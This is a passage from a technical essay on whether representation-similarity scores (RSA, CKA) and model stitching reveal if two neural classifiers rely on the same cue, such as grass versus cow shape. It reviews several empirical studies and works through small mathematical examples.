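A rule that is right 80% of the time needs about 0.72 bits per label to correct its errors, and one that is right 90% of the time needs about 0.47. With the 256 training examples Hermann and Lampinen used, the more accurate hard feature would save about 65 bits, so it would be worth using only if describing it took at most 65 bits more than describing the easy one. With 10,000 examples, it would save about 2,500 bits. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because nobody can directly measure how many bits a network needs to describe a rule. But on a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks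 switched between features in the same order as an ideal compressor would.

On this account, a cow classifier gains nothing by also learning the cow's shape if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and no other photograph shows grass. The grass rule makes no mistakes on such photographs, however many we collect. More data can even do harm, because a larger dataset can justify learning a complicated but unreliable cue when a smaller one would not.

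Training several networks doesn't help much either. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Each half predicted the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues tried larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles, but the predictions always depended entirely on the digit. An ensemble would have helped if some of its members had relied on the vehicle.

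Informal experiments from 2026 suggest that we can also predict which of two features a text classifier will rely on when both fit its training labels. The experimenter combined 37 features, such as the language of a passage or whether it contains code, into 663 pairs. For each pair, a small language model learned to separate passages that differed in both features, for example Spanish code from English prose. When it then saw Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language. The experimenter gave each feature a single strength score, and the higher score predicted the winning feature in 92% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. The ranking largely carried over to other language models. Lying and flattery were among the weakest features, so a lie detector trained on data where a stronger cue accompanies lying would probably learn that cue instead.

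When two cues were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the classifier relied on. So separately trained classifiers should share a cue mainly when it is much stronger than the alternatives. The experimenter left most of the coding to AI and thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but the overall pattern fits the earlier results on images.

### Cues inherited from a pretrained model

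Many developers take a large pretrained network and train a small classifier on its representations, so a flaw in the pretrained network can affect all the classifiers built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such flaws in networks pretrained without class labels.

Kauffmann and colleagues used PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, to build a detector of COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two collections. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. But in the more varied collection, it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 scans without COVID-19. This 40% false positive rate is rough because the sample is so small. They then traced which parts of two images made PubMedCLIP represent them as similar. For pairs of scans with COVID-19, it was text printed on both images, so the flaw was already in PubMedCLIP before they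 trained the detector.

They also built truck and fish classifiers on three general-purpose pretrained models, and compared them with an ordinary supervised network. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo added to every image | Fish | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
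| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

CLIP learns to match images with captions, which rewards reading any text in the image, including the logo on a garbage truck. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to recognise two crops of one picture as the same picture, and a person in the middle of the picture appears in most crops. Two fish classifiers built on different pretrained models could therefore rely on the same cue, the angler holding the fish. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy on trucks with the added logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, which is good evidence that the flaw came from the pretrained layers.

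Kauffmann and colleagues attribute such flaws more to how the models learn than to the data. However, a comparison of 89 image models found that biases towards spurious features correlated strongly across models and depended far more on the training data than on the training method. Both explanations can hold for different cues, and both make it likely that classifiers from different developers share some spurious cues.

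If two classifiers keep the same pretrained layers unchanged, as the face classifiers in the CelebA study did, CKA at those layers is 1 regardless of which cues the classifiers use.

### The same role but a tenth of the variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two features at once through separate outputs. The inputs were again 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one of these numbers, and the hard feature was the parity of four others. The two features varied independently, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new inputs.

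For the layer just before the outputs, Lampinen and colleagues then predicted each neuron's activation from the value of one feature alone and recorded the share of the layer's total variance this explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports shares of over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

Yet each feature fully determined one of the two outputs. The 2024 study checked this by shifting the activations along one feature's direction. A large enough shift flipped that feature's output for every input and left the other output unchanged. The hard feature needed a smaller shift, as we would expect if the activations vary less along its direction.

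Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank. Frequency also matters, since a feature present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. But we can't simply correct a score for difficulty, because the imbalance sometimes reverses. In some experiments, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although they had learned colour first. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout slightly favoured the hard feature.

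The imbalance also affects which cue the next classifier uses. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A feature that a pretrained model represents strongly is therefore a likely cue for models built on it.

### What unequal variance does to RSA and CKA

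Suppose a cow classifier has two neurons before its last layer. The grass neuron is +√10 for grass and −√10 for sand. The cow neuron is +1 if there is a cow and −1 if there isn't. Their variances on a balanced test set are 10 and 1. If the last layer gives the grass neuron a weight of 1/√10 and the cow neuron a weight of 1, changing the background and removing the cow each change the output by 2, so the two features affect the output equally.

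When the features vary independently across the test photographs, CKA depends only on the variances. If feature k has variance a_k in one network and b_k in the other, then

CKA = Σ a_k b_k / √(Σ a_k² · Σ b_k²)

Our classifier shares one of its two equally important features with a classifier that encodes only grass, and the other with a classifier that encodes only cows. However, its CKA is 10/√101 = 0.995 with the grass classifier and 1/√101 = 0.10 with the cow classifier. RSA with squared distances gives the same values on a large balanced test set.

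A cue that neither classifier uses can produce nearly all of their CKA score. Suppose the last layer ignores the grass neuron, so the output depends only on the cow neuron. A second classifier ignores the same grass neuron but has an ear-tag neuron of variance 1 in place of the cow neuron. The two classifiers use no common feature and disagree on half of the photographs, yet their CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99. Deleting both grass neurons changes no outputs but reduces CKA to 0.

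A decisive feature can also have almost no effect on CKA. If both classifiers have the cow neuron, they are identical and CKA is 1. Replacing the cow neuron in one classifier with an ear-tag neuron changes that classifier's decision on half of the photographs but lowers CKA by only 0.01.

The networks given digits and vehicles may be a real example of a cue that is represented but not used. Their predictions did not depend on the vehicle, but *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports, from an analysis of their strongest internal directions, that they had still learned it.

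We could try to fix the score by rescaling every feature to the same variance. For the cow and ear-tag classifiers, this lowers CKA from 0.99 to 0.5, which is still too high for two classifiers that use none of the same features. In a real network, we would also have to know what the features are to rescale them.

### Several ways to compute a hard feature

Lampinen and colleagues also used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features, with five networks for each pair. Two networks that computed the parity of the same two sets of inputs could have representations less similar to each other than to those of a network that only copied single inputs. This happened with both Euclidean and cosine distances.

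Hermann and Lampinen's earlier image experiments gave a similar result. The average RSA score was 0.62 for two networks trained to recognise shape, but only 0.41 for two trained to recognise texture, the hardest of the three properties. Two untrained networks also scored 0.62, so the texture-trained networks were less alike by this measure than untrained ones.

Unequal variance can't be the whole explanation, because these texture networks had only one task. Lampinen and colleagues point out that networks can compute the same nonlinear feature in several ways that no linear map converts into each other. For example, XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network can compute it by subtracting a neuron for "both inputs are 1" from a neuron for "at least one input is 1". Another can add a neuron for "only the first input is 1" to a neuron for "only the second input is 1".

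| Inputs | XOR | First network's neurons | Second network's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two networks have identical outputs, but their representations differ. In the first network, the two middle rows have the same representation and the first and last rows are furthest apart. In the second, the two pairs are swapped. The other four distances are equal. RSA with squared distances is −1, the lowest possible score, and CKA is 0.2.

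These results are a problem for anyone who uses a similarity score to look for good classifiers. Spurious features, such as a colour or a printed mark, are often easier than the intended ones. If the results carry over to ordinary photographs, two classifiers that share a shortcut will tend to score higher than two that have both learned the real object.

### When geometry does follow function

For linear networks, there is a precise account of when similar geometry implies similar function. As the first section described, Braun and colleagues showed that the hidden representation of a network with two linear layers can be rearranged almost arbitrarily without changing the network's outputs. They also prove that a network with such an arbitrary representation need not perform badly on noisy inputs or new data, because performance in both cases depends only on what the two layers compute together.

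Noise in the weights is different. A large representation amplifies noise in the last layer, and large weights in the last layer amplify noise in the first. The network that tolerates this best keeps both small. A simplified version shows why this ties geometry to function. Suppose a neuron carries a feature of variance 1 multiplied by g, and the feature's overall weight in the output is w. The last layer must then multiply the neuron by w/g. The cost is

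g² + w²/g²

which is smallest when g² = |w|. The variance that the feature takes up then equals the size of its weight in the output. For the cow classifier that used both features equally, w is 1 for each. The cost is 12.1 with variances of 10 and 1, and 4 with variances of 1 and 1. A feature with no weight in the output gets no variance at all, so the ignored grass neurons would disappear, and the cow and ear-tag classifiers would get the CKA of 0 that they deserve.

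*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends this to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. It covers three kinds of change that leave the outputs unchanged: adding neurons that the last layer ignores or whose effects cancel, duplicating neurons, and scaling a neuron up while scaling its outgoing weight down. These changes can alter the representational geometry more in wider networks. For typical image inputs and ReLU neurons, they can bring the RSA score with any reference arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. With 100 test images, 4,949 extra neurons are enough.

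But if we choose the version of the network with the smallest weights, the useless neurons vanish and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Under some further conditions, only one geometry is then possible. Theiss and colleagues also argue that hard tasks don't by themselves force networks to be alike, because a network with spare neurons can still represent the same features in different ways. Yamins and Nayebi assumed networks without spare neurons when they defended similarity measures, as described in the previous section.

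Starting from small weights and penalising large ones both push trained networks towards this ideal. Braun and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits from small initial weights, and its representation did reflect the classes, though they could still rearrange it afterwards into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted class in the training set. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) report that the bias towards easy features generally persists when training penalises large weights. This doesn't contradict the theory, which covers networks with a single hidden layer, but it does mean that a penalty on weights doesn't guarantee that variance matches use.

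Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, criticise RSA and CKA on other grounds. They trained networks on handwritten digits with an extra penalty that made individual neurons specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. RSA similarity was 0.961 between specialised and ordinary networks and 0.958 between pairs of ordinary networks, while CKA was 0.976 for both comparisons. A measure of how similarly the neurons are organised fell from 0.958 between ordinary networks to 0.502 between specialised and ordinary ones. Bertram and colleagues conclude that RSA and CKA can't show whether two networks share the same internal circuits.

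That seems right, but it is weaker evidence about shared features. A "cow" neuron and a "grass" neuron carry the same information as two neurons that respond to their sum and difference, and RSA and CKA ignore this kind of rotation by design. The specialised networks did average lower accuracy than the ordinary ones on heavily blurred digits (28.2% against 31.8%), but the difference is small and could come from the penalty itself.

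The best empirical support for similarity scores comes from Almudévar and Ortega, who made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers. When each layer could be reconstructed almost perfectly from the other, the two were almost always interchangeable. Many pairs with low similarity were interchangeable too. But a high CKA doesn't guarantee near-perfect reconstruction. The cow and ear-tag classifiers have a CKA of 0.99, yet the best reconstruction of either from the other recovers only 10/11 (91%) of the variance, and the missing 9% is the only part that either classifier uses.

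## Why stitching joins classifiers that use different cues

Stitching tests whether one network works with another's representation, instead of comparing the geometry of the two. This would give the right answer for the cow and ear-tag classifiers, which have a CKA of 0.99 because both contain a large grass neuron that neither uses. If we feed the ear-tag classifier's two neurons into the cow classifier's last layer through a linear map, the stitched network performs no better than chance when ear tags, grass and cows vary independently. However, it makes no mistakes if every cow in the photographs wears an ear tag and nothing else does.

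### Joining two networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general method for comparing networks. The usual procedure is:

1. Cut two trained networks at the same layer. Keep the first layers of one (the sender) and the last layers of the other (the receiver), and freeze their weights.
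2. Put a small new layer, the stitch, between them.
3. Train only the stitch, so that the joined network gives the correct labels for a set of training images.
4. Measure the joined network's accuracy on new images and compare it with the receiver's own accuracy.

For an image x, the joined network computes r(s(a(x))), where a is the sender's first layers, s is the stitch and r is the receiver's last layers. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as the joined network's error minus the intact receiver's error. If the penalty is zero or negative, the two networks count as compatible at that layer.

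In image networks, the stitch is usually a 1×1 convolution. A middle layer of a convolutional network outputs a grid with a list of numbers at each position, for example a 7 by 7 grid with 64 numbers at each position. The 1×1 convolution replaces each list with weighted sums of its own entries, using the same weights at every position. With 64 numbers in and 64 out, it has 4,096 weights. The convolution can't move information from one part of the image to another.

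Bansal and colleagues chose such a weak layer as a compromise. Without a stitching layer, two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would seem incompatible. If we retrained the whole receiver, it could learn to work with almost any sender, even an untrained one. As a check, they stitched untrained senders to trained receivers and found a high penalty, especially at later layers.

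Unlike CKA, stitching is also unaffected by neurons that don't matter for the task, because the stitching layer can give them zero weight. When Bansal and colleagues compared networks trained with and without labels on CIFAR-10, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 percentage points. They concluded that training tends to produce "essentially the same internal representations", and that networks with very different representations "would fail to be stitching connected".

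The terms "sender" and "receiver" come from *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023), which states the underlying belief more carefully: if two representations can serve similar purposes, they must in some sense encode similar information.

A low stitching penalty doesn't show that two classifiers use the same cue. If every triangle is red and every circle is blue, a shape neuron and a colour neuron are interchangeable, so stitching one classifier to the other carries no penalty. Now suppose the labels follow shape, and colour matches shape in only 90% of the images. Stitching a colour sender to the shape receiver lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%, a penalty of 10 points. Stitching a shape sender to the colour receiver raises accuracy from 90% to 100%, a penalty of −10 points. The penalty measures how well the sender's cue predicts the labels in these images, and a spurious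 feature can predict them perfectly.

### Colour senders and a digit receiver

Smith and colleagues tested this with trained networks and variants of colour MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained a separate network on each of these variants:

| Variant | Digit in the picture | Background colour | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | yes | always the same for a given digit | the digit, which is also the colour's number |
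| Digit | yes | random | the digit |
| Colour | yes, chosen at random | one of ten | the colour |
| Colour-Only | no | one of ten | the colour |

The Digit network can't succeed by relying on colour, and the Colour network can't succeed by relying on shape. The Colour-Only network has never seen a digit. Smith and colleagues used the Digit network as the receiver. They trained and tested the stitches on Correlated pictures because a researcher with a biased dataset would normally have only that dataset.

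They cut the networks at five places. At each cut, stitching any of the senders to the Digit receiver gave higher accuracy than the Digit network had by itself. At the first cut, either the Colour or the Colour-Only sender raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%. By the usual standard, a network that responds to colour and one that responds to shape are fully compatible.

Bansal and colleagues also suggested that a sender that improves a receiver has the better representation. By that rule, the Colour-Only and Digit representations would each be better than the other, because a Digit sender also raised the Colour-Only network's score on Correlated pictures from 68.6% to 98.5%.

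However, a less interesting possible explanation for these results is that the first layers of a colour classifier preserve the digit's shape, even though the later layers don't use it. The stitch could then give the receiver the shape information it uses. Colour information can also leak through. Stitching the Digit network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%, probably because the stitch had learned to use colour that the original network did not use.

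### Removing the receiver's cue

To rule out a leak of shape information, Smith and colleagues trained and tested a stitch on plain patches of colour instead of digits. The stitch joined a Colour-Only sender to a receiver trained on ordinary greyscale digits. The joined network's output counted as correct if it was "0" for the first colour, "1" for the second, and so on. Its accuracy was 100% at every cut, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on real digits. The patches contained no shapes, so the stitch must have turned colours into activations that the receiver classifies as digits.

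An untrained sender also reached 100% at every cut in this test, because ten plain colours are so easy to distinguish that random layers keep them apart. The result therefore gives very little evidence about what the Colour-Only network had learned. It also weakens the earlier argument that untrained senders would reveal a stitch that was too powerful.

Next, they replaced the sender with noise. They drew one random set of activations for each class and produced examples by adding more random noise to it. The noise stitched successfully into the Digit network. They then did the same with 1,000 classes and an ImageNet classifier, and also tried several pairs of real networks. This table gives the accuracy in per cent:

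| Sender's data and receiver | Cut before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before last layer | Receiver's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.77 | 96.59 | 100 | 76.13 |
| Ten ImageNet classes into birdsong | 15.40 | 25.00 | 88.40 | 77.98 |
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.39 | 61.53 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.61 | 17.60 | 49.17 | 76.13 |

Stitching with the noise failed at the first two cuts, but accuracy was between 96.59% and 100% from the third block on, well above the ImageNet network's accuracy on photographs. The birdsong network had learned to identify ten bird species from pictures of their sounds. Its last layer could also sort ImageNet photographs into ten classes, although accuracy at earlier cuts stayed below the birdsong network's own accuracy.

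Stylized ImageNet consists of photographs repainted so that local texture no longer reveals the class, which forces a network trained on it to rely on shape. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet rely more on texture. Stitching the early layers of an ordinary network to the later layers of a Stylized one worked from the third block on, but stitching in the other direction never worked.

Smith and colleagues attribute this failure to the Stylized network's low accuracy, 56.18% on its own task, rather than to stitching correctly detecting that the cues differ. A receiver can't separate two classes that the sender often confuses. Whether a stitch passes also depends on the baseline. The ordinary network gets only about 7% of Stylized pictures right, so the same stitches would all pass if we compared them with the receiver's performance on the sender's data.

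Another experiment cut a digit classifier and joined it back to itself with a stitch trained on labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to produce the answer "8". This also worked, particularly when the cut was at a later layer. The network must represent a 7 differently from an 8 to tell them apart, yet the stitch easily mapped one to the other. Because the sender and receiver share every cue here, the result is evidence of the stitch's flexibility, not another case of mismatched cues.

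The same flexibility appears in networks that generate images. Smith and colleagues connected an encoder for pictures of clothes to a decoder for handwritten digits, and the combined network generated recognisable digits from pictures of clothes.

### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think that stitching succeeds largely because the sender's representations form well-separated clusters, one for each class, and that it doesn't matter which cues separate the clusters.

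Some linear algebra shows why. Let m₁ to m₁₀ be the centres of ten clusters in the sender's representation, and let t₁ to t₁₀ be activations that the receiver classifies correctly as classes 1 to 10. Such targets always exist for a working receiver, since its own activations for ordinary pictures will do. If no centre is a weighted sum of the others, there is a linear map s with

s(m₁) = t₁, s(m₂) = t₂, …, s(m₁₀) = t₁₀

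because we can choose freely where a linear map sends independent points. If each cluster is small enough, its other members also land close to the target, and the receiver classifies them correctly. Nothing in this argument requires m₁ and t₁ to come from the same feature, or even from the same kind of data. We can also assign the targets in any order, which explains the shifted labels.

A 1×1 convolution is more restricted than a general linear map because it must use the same weights at every position. This may be part of why noise failed at the first cuts of the ImageNet network, although Smith and colleagues also suspect that longer training would have helped.

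At the last cut, the receiver hardly restricts what the stitch can do. Let W be the weights of the receiver's last layer, and suppose the rows of W are independent. Then for any linear classifier M of the sender's representation, some stitch S satisfies WS = M. The stitch can therefore do everything a linear probe can, and success means only that the sender's representation separates the classes. The 88.40% for the birdsong network shows that an ImageNet network separates ImageNet classes, which isn't surprising, and provides almost no information about birdsong.

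To test the cluster explanation, Smith and colleagues made the noise clusters wider. When the radius increased from 0.5 to 1, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0% for a digit receiver cut before the third block, and from 99.8% to 96.6% for a Colour-Only receiver with the same cut. The cluster explanation predicts a fall in accuracy, but these drops are small and both come from a single cut. The argument from linear algebra seems stronger to me than this experiment.

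Almudévar and Ortega reach a similar conclusion from information theory. They prove that, with an ideal receiver and an unrestricted stitch, a sender fits perfectly if and only if its representation contains all the information about the label that the receiver's does. In a dataset where colour and shape each determine the label, a representation of either one contains all the information about the label. Almudévar and Ortega recommend stitching in both directions, since one network may have kept information that the other has lost, but that doesn't help here because the sender fits in both directions.

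They also prove that if two representations are interchangeable for a detailed task, they are interchangeable for any coarser version of it. When they merged the 100 classes of an image dataset into 20 groups, the same pairs of layers were generally at least as compatible as before. This suggests that stitching is least informative for a two-class problem such as "cow" and "no cow", where a sender needs to pass on at most one bit about each photograph.

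### A stricter stitch or a different target

Weakening the stitch did not separate the two cues, because a penalty strong enough to reject the wrong sender also rejected the right one. Smith and colleagues penalised large weights in the stitch between a colour sender and a digit receiver. With a light penalty, accuracy stayed at 99.9% or above at every cut. With a heavier one, it fell to 60% and 66% at two cuts, but at one of those cuts the colour network scored only 23% when stitched to itself.

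Another possible cause is the way the stitch learns. Hernandez and colleagues found that a late layer of one network can often replace a much earlier layer of another, although the receiver would normally receive less processed information there. They suspected that the stitch "hacks" the receiver by giving it unnatural activations that happen to produce the right answer, but their test of this was inconclusive.

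Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found much better evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from unfamiliar ones. Label-trained stitches mostly produced unfamiliar activations, even when the joined network was highly accurate. Within a single network, each layer should also be most similar to itself, but label-trained stitching identified the right layer only 64% of the time in a convolutional network and 24% in a vision transformer. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) makes the related point that stitching accuracy can mislead when training optimises it directly.

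Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's activations for the same picture without using the labels. With this method, every layer was most similar to itself.

Direct matching can't separate two cues that always occur together. On red triangles and blue circles, one network's colour neuron has exactly the same value as the other's shape neuron, so a stitch that changes nothing matches them perfectly. The receiving network gets entirely normal activations, even though the two networks use different cues.

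### Images that the sender cannot tell apart

A colour classifier ignores shape, so it represents a red triangle and a red circle identically, while a shape classifier represents them differently. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) uses this difference by requiring the receiver to treat two inputs alike whenever the sender represents them identically.

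The inputs they use come from Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. An image x′ is identically represented to x by the sender's first layers a if

‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ / ‖a(x)‖ ≤ δ

for some small δ. To make one, we start with random pixels and repeatedly adjust them to bring a(x′) closer to a(x). The sender then has almost the same activations for both images, but x′ need not resemble x in any respect that the sender ignores.

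The relation depends on direction, because a network that gives every image the same representation ignores every change that any other network ignores, but other networks don't ignore everything it ignores. Nanda and colleagues also found that two ordinary networks with a CKA of 0.967 scored only about 0.6 out of 1 on a measure of how much they ignore the same changes.

Athanasiadis and colleagues replace each training image with an identically represented one, train the stitch on these, and then test the joined network on ordinary images. What the stitch learns depends on its target. They compare four:

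| Objective | What the stitch must achieve | Who supplies the target |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-label matching | the joined network outputs the correct label | the dataset |
| Soft-label matching | the joined network outputs the receiver's own class probabilities | the receiver |
| Direct matching | the stitch outputs the receiver's activations at the cut | the receiver |
| Latent matching | the joined network reproduces the receiver's activations at the cut and at later layers, up to the one before the output | the receiver |

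If b stands for the receiver's original first layers, the first three objectives minimise

hard: CE(r(s(a(x))), y)

soft: CE(r(s(a(x))), r(b(x)))

direct: ‖s(a(x)) − b(x)‖

where y is the label and CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the error in predicted probabilities. Latent matching, which Athanasiadis and colleagues introduced, adds up the errors in the activations at several layers, each divided by the size of the target. It is less strict than direct matching because errors at the cut matter less if later layers remove them, but stricter than soft-label matching because getting the final answer right isn't enough.

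With the hard-label objective, the stitch learns the same thing from x′ as from x, because a(x′) is almost the same as a(x) and y is still the label of the original image. The new images don't help because this objective never runs the intact receiver on them. In the other three objectives, the target changes from r(b(x)) or b(x) to r(b(x′)) or b(x′), so it shows whether the receiver responds to a difference that barely changes the sender's representation.

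A colour sender represents red triangles and red circles identically, but a shape receiver returns 1 for one shape and 0 for the other. The stitch gets the same value from the sender for both, so it can't tell them apart. If the two shapes are equally common, the best output under soft-label matching is 0.5 for every image, red or blue. On ordinary red triangles and blue circles, the joined network therefore agrees with the intact receiver only by chance.

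### Pixel shortcuts and unseen cues

To test the method on trained networks, Athanasiadis and colleagues used CIFAR-10 pictures with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class, a cue much like the planted pixels in the RSA studies. They stitched four senders into the same ordinary CIFAR-10 network:

- the network itself
- a network trained on the same data from a different random start
- a network trained mostly without labels, with only its last layer trained on them
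- a network trained on pictures with the coloured pixel

The pixel-trained network did barely better than chance on pictures without the pixel, whereas ordinary networks were about equally accurate with and without it, so they relied on different cues. The stitches for the pixel-trained sender used pictures that contained both the pixel and the object, so each network had the cue it needed.

Accuracy alone can hide disagreements about individual pictures, so Athanasiadis and colleagues compared the full lists of class probabilities. If g is the receiver's list and h is the joined network's, their agreement on one picture is

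(g · h) / max(g · g, h · h)

This is 1 if the lists are identical, and 0.1 if the receiver is certain of its answer and the joined network gives all ten classes equal probability.

With ordinary training images, all four objectives, including direct matching, gave high similarity at the later layers, even for the pixel-trained sender. With identically represented inputs, the similarity for the pixel-trained sender soon fell to chance under the soft-label, direct and latent objectives. It fell less sharply for the other senders, in the expected order, and the network itself scored highest. Similarity under hard-label matching, which serves as a control, barely changed, showing that the generated images still carried the information the sender needed for the labels.

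The second test used coloured pixels, a cue that neither network had seen in training. The sender had been trained on ten ImageNet classes and the receiver on CIFAR-10. Athanasiadis and colleagues added the pixels to the pictures used to train and test the stitch, then measured how much agreement fell when they reassigned the pixels in the test pictures to the wrong classes. A large fall means that the stitch had learned to exploit the pixels.

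Ordinary training led to reliance on the class-specific pixels under every objective, most of all when each class's pixel also had a fixed position. Using identically represented inputs greatly reduced this effect, often to nearly zero, except under hard-label matching. The reduction probably occurs because the receiver's response to a generated image no longer follows the original class closely enough for the pixel to predict that response.

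Athanasiadis and colleagues then revisited an earlier claim that networks trained to resist adversarial examples are functionally similar to ordinary ones. With the new training images, the two kinds of network were less similar than they had appeared under ordinary stitching. The most similar pairs were those in which both networks were resistant.

The main results carried over to other architectures and to larger images, but no objective was best in every case. For a small vision transformer, direct matching best prevented the use of unseen cues. For a larger one, soft-label matching failed the simplest check, which is to recover a good stitch between a network and itself, so a low score from that combination of objective and network would mean very little.

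The authors acknowledge that they studied only image classifiers and that nobody has an independent standard of functional similarity for checking the scores. They judged the method by whether its results agreed with what they knew about the training data. This works well for a pixel planted in that data but is less helpful for two networks from unknown sources.

The score is also uncertain because it depends on which images are generated, and infinitely many images can have nearly the same representation. Nanda and colleagues generated some images without regard to the second network and designed others to disturb it. With the second kind, the score for two ordinary networks fell from about 0.6 to below 0.1, and even the score for two networks trained to resist adversarial examples fell from over 0.9 to about 0.1. Two networks can therefore rely on the same recognisable feature and still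 score low because they respond differently to odd patterns of pixels. The score for two networks trained on the same data from different random starts is a fairer reference point than a perfect score.

### The same cue or the intended one

Identically represented inputs help to tell different cues apart, but they don't show whether a shared cue is spurious. The next table gives the agreement between joined network and receiver on red triangles and blue circles, if soft-label matching works perfectly and the generated images vary the ignored feature at random:

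| Sender's only feature | Receiver's only feature | Ordinary training images | Identically represented inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape | 100% | 100% |
| Colour | Colour | 100% | 100% |
| Colour | Shape | 100% | 50% |
| Shape | Colour | 100% | 50% |

The new images lower the score in the last two rows but not in the first two, because a second colour classifier ignores exactly the same changes as the first. If shape is the intended feature, a pair of good classifiers and a pair of bad ones both score 100%. Athanasiadis and colleagues didn't stitch two pixel-trained networks together, but by this reasoning such a pair should score about as high as two ordinary networks, or higher if relying on the pixel makes the networks differ less.

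The method doesn't preserve the direction of a cue's effect either. In the opposed pair from earlier, the "cow" output is 0.9 − 0.8s and the "beach" output is 0.1 + 0.8s. Each is 1 minus the other, so a linear stitch converts between them without error.

Stitching can join classifiers that use different cues if the networks encode more features than they use. The generated images preserve everything in the sender's representation at the cut, including features that its later layers ignore. If two classifiers both encode cows and grass, but one uses only the cow and the other only the grass, each representation contains the feature that the other classifier uses, so stitching succeeds in both directions. A strong score therefore shows that the sender has kept the features that the receiver uses, but not that the sender's own output depends on them.

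For the same reason, identically represented inputs wouldn't help with the 40 face classifiers. Every pair would still satisfy the soft-label, direct and latent objectives perfectly at any layer they share.

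## Choosing test inputs that pull the cues apart

If we already suspect a particular cue, we don't need to generate images from a network's activations. We can leave both classifiers as they are and change the cue in the pictures on which we compare them. For a cow classifier that may rely on grass, there are three ways to do this:

- Remove the cue by putting every scene in front of plain grey.
- Randomise the cue by choosing grass or sand for each picture without regard to the label.
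- Make the cue conflict with the intended feature by putting every cow on sand and using grass for every picture without a cow.

### What each change predicts

Take the shape and colour neurons again, with shape as the intended feature. In the training data, triangles are red and circles are blue. The table gives each classifier's accuracy and the pair's CKA on a large, balanced test set:

| Test pictures | Both use shape | Both use colour | One uses shape, one colour |
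|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches the label | 100%, 100%; CKA 1 | 100%, 100%; CKA 1 | 100%, 100%; CKA 1 |
| Colour removed | 100%, 100%; CKA 1 | 50%, 50%; CKA undefined | 100%, 50%; CKA undefined |
| Colour randomised | 100%, 100%; CKA 1 | 50%, 50%; CKA 1 | 100%, 50%; CKA 0 |
| Colour in conflict | 100%, 100%; CKA 1 | 0%, 0%; CKA 1 | 100%, 0%; CKA 1 |

Randomising the colour of the test inputs is the most informative change. CKA then shows whether the classifiers share a feature, and accuracy shows whether that feature is the intended one. We need both measurements because CKA is 1 whether both classifiers use the intended feature or both use colour.

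Removing the colour gives the colour neuron the same value for every picture, so CKA becomes 0/0. In a real network, other neurons would still vary a little, and because CKA ignores overall scale, this small variation would determine the whole score. Removing a cue can also make a classifier that relies on it look as if it doesn't. The Waterbirds network from the first section did well on grey backgrounds, although scenery, when present, affected its predictions more than the birds did.

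A conflict has the largest effect on accuracy, but with two classes it doesn't lower CKA, because the colour neuron becomes the exact negative of the shape neuron. This problem almost disappears with more classes. Suppose there are C equally common classes, each network has one neuron per class, and each picture gets the colour of a randomly chosen wrong class. The covariance between the shape neuron and the colour neuron for the same class is −1/C², and for two different classes it is 1/(C²(C − 1)). Squaring and adding these gives 1/(C²(C − 1)), while the same sum within either network is (C − 1)/C². Therefore

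CKA = 1/(C − 1)²

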